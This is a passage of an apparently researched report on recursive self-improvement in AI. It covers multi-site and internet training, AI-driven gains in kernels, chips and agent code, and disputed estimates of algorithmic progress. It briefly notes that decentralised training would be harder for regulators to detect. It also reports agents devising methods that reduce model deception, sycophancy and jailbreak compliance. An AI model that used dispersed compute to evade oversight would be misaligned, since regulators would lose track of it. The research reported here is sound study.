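Large developers have already trained models across several buildings with ordinary data parallelism. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way, probably using between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper end matches Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, so this training run was at or near the 2025 frontier. Epoch AI thinks Google used two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on one campus.

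Tests over longer distances have been smaller or less complete. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested a similar approach in May 2025 on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network that would let data centres in different regions train models together. Its Fairwater site in Wisconsin is meant to draw several gigawatts by itself.

Other companies were concentrating on single sites when Epoch AI wrote its study in October 2025. OpenAI's Abilene data centre was due to grow from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts. A single campus doesn't need long-distance links, which can fail, or permits from several states. It can also run training methods that need more communication, if these turn out to be better. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to secure as much power as they can in one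 place and to spread a training run across sites only when they have to, most likely at scales above 10 gigawatts.

### Training over the public internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across a large company's own clusters from training by a community over the internet. Community projects have much slower connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

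The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to get around this. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first language model with 10 billion parameters to be trained jointly by contributors around the world. They exchanged updates every 100 steps, compressed to eight bits. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of communication, so the chips were waiting for roughly a sixth of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score around 98 on its capabilities index, similar to a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute. Training over the internet therefore does not seem to have wasted much compute, though this is based on a single comparison.

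INTELLECT-2 applied reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, anyone could contribute whatever chips they had, without permission. More than 800 machines took part, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as training on them. This division of work suited the internet because most contributors only had to download weights and send back text. The technical report, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), describes checks on the contributors' computations, since strangers might send false results.

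Although Prime Intellect specialises in distributed training, it went back to a single centralised cluster for its next and larger run, INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes another system in which generation and training each run at their own pace, so the company could later use much the same approach on distributed machines.

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 1,000 times less than the largest runs, such as Grok 4, used. The gap is closing because compute for internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in the middle of 2031.

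Epoch AI doubts that community projects can keep up this pace, mainly because they would have to attract so many chips. The largest active network it found was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest computing collaboration so far. At its peak speed, it could have completed a training run of roughly GPT-4's scale, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier run in 2025, but its members would need a comparable reason to take part.

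### More sites, same chips

Spreading a training run mainly helps with electricity and the size of sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts are hard to supply in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's scenario are near existing gas power plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Smaller sites can also get connected to the grid sooner, since American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for over 200 megawatts.

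The developer still has to obtain the chips, because spreading them across 23 sites does not let them do more computing. The 10-gigawatt run would need about 3.7 million chips, and the racks that hold them would cost around $150 billion, more than 350 times as much as the network.

Distributed training can make better use of existing chips. Because the groups of chips in Decoupled DiLoCo run at their own speed, a developer can combine old and new chips, or borrow idle ones for part of a run. In one experiment, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* started with four groups and raised the number to 16 for half of the total computing. Training took 62% of its original time, compared with 80% for data parallelism with the same additions. The total amount of computing did not change, so the gain came entirely from using otherwise idle chips, and a developer has a limited number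 of those.

Multi-site training matters for self-improvement mostly when the developer trains a successor. A company with ten equal sites could, at best, shorten a training run that takes ten months at one site to about one month, and so finish a cycle of self-improvement sooner. The new model would lose some quality, and the chips at all ten sites could not run agents or experiments during that month. Shortening the next run further would take more chips or better algorithms.

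Spreading the work could also make it harder to oversee. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, single large data centres appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Epoch AI thinks a handful of large sites on a private fibre network would also be easy to track. Thousands of small machines on the internet would be much harder to find, and many proposals for regulating AI assume that training on such machines will stay far behind the frontier.

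## What have AI systems improved in AI software and hardware?

Running agents in many data centres speeds up recursive self-improvement only if the agents improve the next model or the chips it runs on. Several companies have reported such improvements. These reports are easier to judge if we know what the AI system changed, who or what evaluated the result, how much of the work people did, whether the gain helped the system that made it, and how large the improved component is.

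### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind agent that improves programs by trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what a person has to provide: a program that already runs, however crude, with markings on the parts that may change, and a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It draws one program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
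2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model to suggest a change.
3. It applies the change, which gives a new program.
4. It runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. It stores the program and its score in the database, where later cycles can build on them.

The database favours high scorers but keeps some programs that differ from them, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. The language model can make many bad suggestions without doing harm, because the system discards any program that fails its tests. To save computing power, the system runs harder tests only on candidates that pass easy ones.

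AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks operate on. After 15 successive changes, the program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method of the previous 56 years.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. Results were worse when every suggestion started from the original program instead of building on earlier suggestions. On the matrix problem, results were also worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small language model. The second finding matters for RSI because it means that AlphaEvolve improves when its language model does.

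### Gains at Google, in parts and as a whole

Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing systems, including the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job according to the processor capacity and memory the job would use.

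AlphaEvolve improved a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel splits large matrix multiplications into tiles, and AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the best tile size, which depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve also improved the code for attention, the operation that lets a model relate different parts of a text to one another, and an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip.

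| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain on the component | Gain on the whole | Who or what judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Not given separately | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | A simulator, then measurements across all data centres |
| Rule for tile sizes in a training kernel | 23% faster on average | Gemini's training time 1% shorter | Timing on real TPUs, including matrix shapes kept out of the search |
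| Attention kernel for running a model | 32% faster | Not given | Timing and automatic tests, then human experts |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | Probably none | Verification software and TPU designers |

The last row is marked "probably none" because Google's software later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve's edit. The edit did show that AlphaEvolve could work in the language chip designers use.

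The kernel result shows how a large gain on one component can have a small effect on the whole. If the kernel does 23% more work in the same time, its running time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. Since this shortened the whole training run by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore only cut a 100-day run to about 95 days. At Eth and Davidson's estimated pace of software progress, a 1% gain equals less than three days of progress.

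The kernel gain fed back into the system that produced it, since Gemini models supply AlphaEvolve's suggestions and the next Gemini trains slightly faster. But finishing a training run 1% sooner hardly makes the next model better at suggesting programs. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each turn of this loop takes months. They suggest that training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds could strengthen the loop, but they had not tried it.

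A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing TPUs. According to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, the agent proposed a circuit that was counterintuitive but efficient enough to go into the next generation of the chip. It also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken months of human effort. The update gives no figure for how much either change improved a chip or a training run.

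The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, reportedly used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, while Google reported a 1% improvement for Gemini. These are the companies' own claims, and the two results cover different amounts of code. Specialists had also probably worked far more on Gemini's training code, which would have left less to improve. A leading AI developer should therefore expect smaller gains than a company whose code has had less work.

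People still do much of the work before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules led to valid solutions. Claims that AlphaEvolve reduced months of work to days may leave out this preparation and cover only the search. Kernels are an easier case because engineers know from the start that they want them to run faster and still give the right answers.

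### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's best-known claim about AI and chip design is older and more controversial. Designers have to decide where to put each of a chip's many large blocks, such as units of memory. A good arrangement keeps the wires between them short. In 2020, Google announced a reinforcement learning system, now called AlphaChip, to do this. It places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score for the finished layout.

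Google published its AlphaChip method in *Nature* in 2021 and said it could produce a chip layout in under six hours. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google also claimed in the paper that AlphaChip saved thousands of hours of human effort on each new TPU.

Other researchers had trouble checking this. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the *Nature* paper left out critical steps of the method and most of the data needed to repeat it. The *Nature* paper had offered the code "upon reasonable request". Communications of the ACM reported that in January 2022 Google released a software framework that it said reproduced the method.

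*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation, was one of two papers that year to cast doubt on Google's results. Communications of the ACM later reported that Markov and another specialist, Madden of Binghamton University, had data showing that AlphaChip was worse than many other tools. The magazine asked Google for results on public benchmarks but received none.

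In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google objected that the evaluation by Cheng and colleagues had not been peer reviewed and did not follow standard machine learning practices. Google also pointed out that it had used AlphaChip for its Axion processors and three more generations of TPU, with each TPU generation using it for a larger share of the blocks and showing a wider lead over human experts. The chip company MediaTek has also adapted the technique, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

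Google compared AlphaChip with human experts, while the critics compared it with other software. Google's use of AlphaChip in real chips is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, since a bad layout would be an expensive mistake. But Google made its comparison itself, and a tool that outperforms people may not outperform other software. The critics may not have run AlphaChip as Google does. Google could settle much of the dispute by running its own version on public benchmarks.

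Even if Google is right, AlphaChip contributes only indirectly to its own improvement. Better TPUs help Google's AI research in general, including work on AlphaChip's successors, but only after a factory has made the chips and Google has installed them.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, a chip for running its models. The company said that it had gone from concept to a design ready for manufacture in nine months, which it called the fastest chip design ever. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that engineers gave a model components they had already optimised, and it used large amounts of compute to search for better settings. He said that this made the components considerably smaller and saved weeks.

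If AI saved four weeks, for example, the 39-week design would have taken about 43 weeks without it. AI would then have shortened the project by about 9%, and the company's engineers and methods would account for most of the project's speed. Jalapeño could help OpenAI's research by running more copies of its models, but only once the chips are in use.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip improve things other than themselves. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more literal kind of self-improvement, a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

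Their system works on coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes this code but not the model. It started with a single agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then went through 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
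2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some of the benchmark's tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included better editing tools and better ways to handle long inputs.

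Zhang and colleagues also tested whether earlier improvements helped to produce later ones, by comparing the full system with a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version did worse, which suggests that agents that had become better at coding had also become better at improving agents. Some changes were useful mainly as a basis for later ones, and the system also did worse without the archive, when every agent built on the latest one.

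This is the clearest case so far of improvements that help produce further improvements, but it has narrow limits. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment, stayed the same throughout. People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for selecting parents, which the system could not change. The starting agent was also deliberately simple, so some of the gain may have come from features that human engineers would have added anyway. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is bounded self-refinement, because the standard of success was fixed.

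More recent systems remove some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the productivity of whole family lines of agents to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

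It is still unclear how much an agent can improve through better code without a better model. Anthropic reports that the SWE-bench scores of successive AI models rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. That gain is larger than the one the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved with a fixed model, though developers also improved the code around their new models over the same period.

### Faster training code

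Anthropic regularly tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model, which is one kind of AI research. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

People wrote the starting code and set the goal, and automatic checks judged the result. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The human figure is the time a person needs to reach a fourfold gain, so it doesn't show how far the same person would get in a week. Anthropic does not report that the test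 made its own training runs faster.

Other companies have reported similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. It also mentions a claim by OpenAI that is closer to real development. In July 2026, the company said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training stages of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this.

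### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has also given its agents problems that require them to devise their own methods. Its April 2026 project examined whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The scoring scale ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the two in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%.

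The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. If the two researchers each worked one 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times the researchers' combined hours on the problem. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases, so the result was more a success on the chosen test than an improvement to Claude. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the project as a step towards models that help to make their own behaviour safer.

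In August 2026, a second project tested more carefully whether such methods carry over. Anthropic asked agents to find training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with prompts designed to get around safety rules. The agents improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable.

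To check that the agents had not just learned to do well on particular tests, Anthropic used safety benchmarks that it had withheld from them, and a tool called Petri that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The best methods passed both checks and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used.

On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for ideas from experienced researchers. For example, if a model behaved honestly in 60% of the test cases, the agents' methods would raise this to 94% and the researchers' ideas would raise it to 68%. Part of the agents' lead may come from testing and revising their methods many times.

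This is stronger evidence than a faster piece of code, because the agents had to devise the methods and the methods worked beyond the original tests. But the agents always had a score to aim for, and people had decided what to measure. The gain also does little to speed up self-improvement directly, because a more honest model is not necessarily better at AI research, although its developers may be able to spend less time checking its work.

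### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues studied what agents do when they have no score to improve. They obtained the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect that the data given to a table-analysing model has changed in character. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

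An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with a budget of $3,000 for model use and more for chips. It could search the web and hand tasks to other agents. The team gave no hints about which approaches looked promising, but it did fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six), and ask for a more readable draft. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as they would a conference submission.

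The two papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewers found some minor results interesting and said the agents' first ideas had resembled their own.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing machines and wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. Before the experiments, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The team found no sign that the agents had faked results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

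The two agents lacked judgement about which ideas deserved more work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money does not explain the failure.

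Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The standard was also high, since plenty of useful research would not get into NeurIPS. But repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

Some earlier AI-written papers have passed peer review. For example, one of three papers by the agent AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. NeurIPS experiments in which two committees judged the same papers suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again.

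Models may be getting better at the kind of judgement these agents lacked. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of the best model from April 2026 in 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

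### The advantage of cheap checks

As expected, AI systems have so far made their largest gains where results are quick and easy to check. Suppose an agent needs to try 1,000 candidates to find a good one. If timing a kernel takes ten seconds, one machine can test all 1,000 in less than three hours. An expert who needs two days to judge a research paper would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to judge 1,000 of them. Testing many candidates can therefore make up for weak ideas when the agent is writing kernels, but not when it is writing research papers.

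A reliable AI reviewer could remove this obstacle, because developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, though they listed serious problems alongside trivial ones. The study doesn't show whether they can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them.

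The pattern has other possible explanations. Companies give their agents problems with a clear score, and they can announce a precise gain only where they have measured one. The two NeurIPS questions lacked a score, but they also differed from kernel tuning in requiring originality and days of sustained work. A fairer test would give agents the same problem with and without access to the scoring method. Jaffe and Sherburn made a comparison of this kind in TasteVal, but it covered too few problems to settle the question.

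If the pattern is real, AI systems would improve kernels, training code and agent tools quickly, but the speed-up could be temporary if the remaining work did not get faster too. How far that would hold back AI progress depends on how much of it comes from problems with a clear score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Its agents are already good at much of this work, but someone still has to choose which of many small improvements deserve an expensive full-scale test.

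## How fast do AI algorithms improve?

AlphaEvolve shortened a Google training run by 1%, which is small compared with the overall progress in AI algorithms. By most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year. If AI systems were already speeding up AI research a great deal, that rate should be rising, so the first problem is to measure it.

### Measuring something nobody can observe

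Researchers infer algorithmic progress from each model's training compute, release date and score on some measure of capability. They count any rise in scores that extra compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. Economists similarly estimate productivity growth as the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. In AI, the unexplained part includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and any error in the other figures distorts it.

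The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a fixed score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and calculate how fast the requirement fell. If one model needed 10²⁵ FLOP and another matched it 18 months later with 10²⁴, the requirement fell tenfold, or about 4.6× a year. With few models, the estimate can be far off. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that monthly rate over a year gives an improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

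The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. In simplified form:

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + quality of the algorithms

Here k is the number of points that ten times the compute adds. An estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that k is about 15 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose a new model uses ten times the compute of one from a year earlier and scores 22 points higher. Compute accounts for 15 of those points. The other 7 are equivalent to a further 2.9-fold increase in compute, so algorithms improved by 2.9× in the year. If k were 12, algorithms would account for 10 points and the estimate would be 6.8×, so a modest error in k can more than double the estimate.

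Both methods need a score that stays informative for years, but most benchmarks become too easy soon after they appear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the method behind the ECI. They estimated a capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score approaches 100% as its capability rises. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

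### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of slightly less than 3× a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later estimated about 3.5× a year for the whole of training. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for a much higher figure in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025).

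| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All training, but mostly pretraining in practice | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

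The estimates differ partly because newer ones try to include post-training, the later stages that shape a pretrained model's behaviour and teach it to reason. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as if they had used about ten times the training compute. But companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate its trend. Ho's overall figure of 10× is a judgement, and he says it could change from one day to the next.

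Unlike most of the others, Scher set out to measure *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute that later developers need to reach a known capability falls. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Catch-up progress affects how quickly dangerous abilities spread, but self-improvement depends more on progress at the frontier, where a developer has no stronger model to copy.

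Scher's figures also depend on how he combined them. He drew a separate line for each of a dozen capability levels, and the slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The weighted average was 57× and the median was 16×. A commenter objected that results so far apart showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the results. When Scher left both out, the average fell only to 44× and the median did not change. He and the commenter disagreed less about the pace than about the method. When they forecast how much less compute would be needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later, Scher said 20 times less and the commenter said about 13 times less.

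The *Rosetta Stone* estimate has the opposite weakness. Its figure of 6× depends on a value of k that Ho, Denain and colleagues took from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Two other methods in the same paper gave 10× and 20×. Fits of this kind can also assume that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the 2024 estimate far too high or too low, and Ho, who led that study, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

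Rougher evidence still suggests that algorithms improve several-fold each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× based on the falling price of using open models. None of this is precise enough to show whether the rate is closer to 3× or 10×, and the difference matters a lot for forecasts.

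### A few changes that pay off at scale

If training efficiency improved 10× a year, it would improve a millionfold in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, and Ho doubts that differences in their designs could explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain came from data. Developers once trained on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add text that other models have written, and pay specialist firms for examples of the tasks they care about.

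In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but using the innovations together gave only 7.9×. Adding published estimates for three further improvements, including better data, raised the total to about 76×, still nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

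Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at several sizes. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. Developers then switched to the Transformer, the design behind today's models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one that required more training. Because the advantage grew with scale, Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

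| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| All changes together | About 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. They also explain why progress was so much slower for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain could be as little as 20×, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would bring in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study's annual rates as 1.5× at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier, but the current version of the study gives 2.1× for the latter.

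If this is right, measured progress can continue for years without anybody inventing anything. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues find no improvement relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

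The evidence for this explanation comes from very small models. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and the 2023 figures come from extending the trend to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Few people have tried to make LSTMs work well at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also did not test the effect of data. Ho points out that in the year before his essay, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

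### What would be left on fixed compute

Effective compute grows through both more chips and better algorithms. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×. The two factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Algorithms therefore account for log 3 ÷ log 15, or 41%. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10× a year instead, they would account for log 10 ÷ log 50, or 59%.

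| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute | Share from algorithms | Doublings a year while compute grows | Doublings a year on fixed compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1× | 10.5× | 32% | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 3× | 15× | 41% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 50× | 59% | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The last column assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. They would not if their gains depend on the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. Suppose a company's training compute is fixed at 100 units. Raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it again to 200 adds nothing, because the run is too small to use the better algorithms. Under the usual assumption, capability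 would have doubled again.

A software-only loop runs on this kind of fixed supply, so the findings affect estimates of the return to research, r, in two opposite ways. If algorithms improve by 10× a year instead of 3×, the same research effort produced about twice as many doublings, and r roughly doubles. But if growing compute produced much of that progress, research effort accounts for less of it, and r falls. The findings led Ho to consider a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, though still possible. He puts the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in one year at about 15%, near the low end of Forethought's range of 10 to 40%.

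Past algorithms may have favoured large scale only because developers expected to have more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. AIs doing research on a fixed set of chips would have the same incentive. They could also work on data, such as by building better practice problems for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale.

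The historical record offers little evidence that small runs can produce large gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But that record has the same bias, because it comes from a period when compute was growing.

### How an acceleration would show up

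If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the compute required for a given score falls along a straight line on a logarithmic graph. If AI sped up this progress, the line would become steeper. For example, if progress went from 3× a year to 9×, the compute required would halve every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. With k at 15 points, the frontier ECI score would rise about 7 points more each year.

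An outsider could not tell where those extra points came from. A company that used 15 times last year's training compute, when everyone expected five times, would gain the same 7 points with no change in the pace of algorithmic progress. Developers have published little about their training compute since 2024, so researchers have to estimate it. An estimate that is too low by a factor of three can make steady algorithmic progress look twice as fast as it is, and an estimate that is too high can hide a real doubling.

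Measuring over a longer period reduces the effect of one-off errors. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute over two years, so a single unusual model would have less influence. But a developer that understated its compute by a larger factor each year would still distort the trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted capability scores they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributes the change to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore make scores rise faster without AI systems having done the research behind it, and the next acceleration could have a similar cause.

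### Have discoveries sped up?

Another approach is to count discoveries, which doesn't require estimating anyone's training compute. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked in public records for a change of pace starting around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

Discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. In mathematics, METR found that progress had probably accelerated, though this was harder to measure. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and the number of new papers in combinatorics almost doubled between January and July, although the number of papers is weak evidence of their value.

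Algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of the seven series that METR examined. Two of them concern the training of neural networks:

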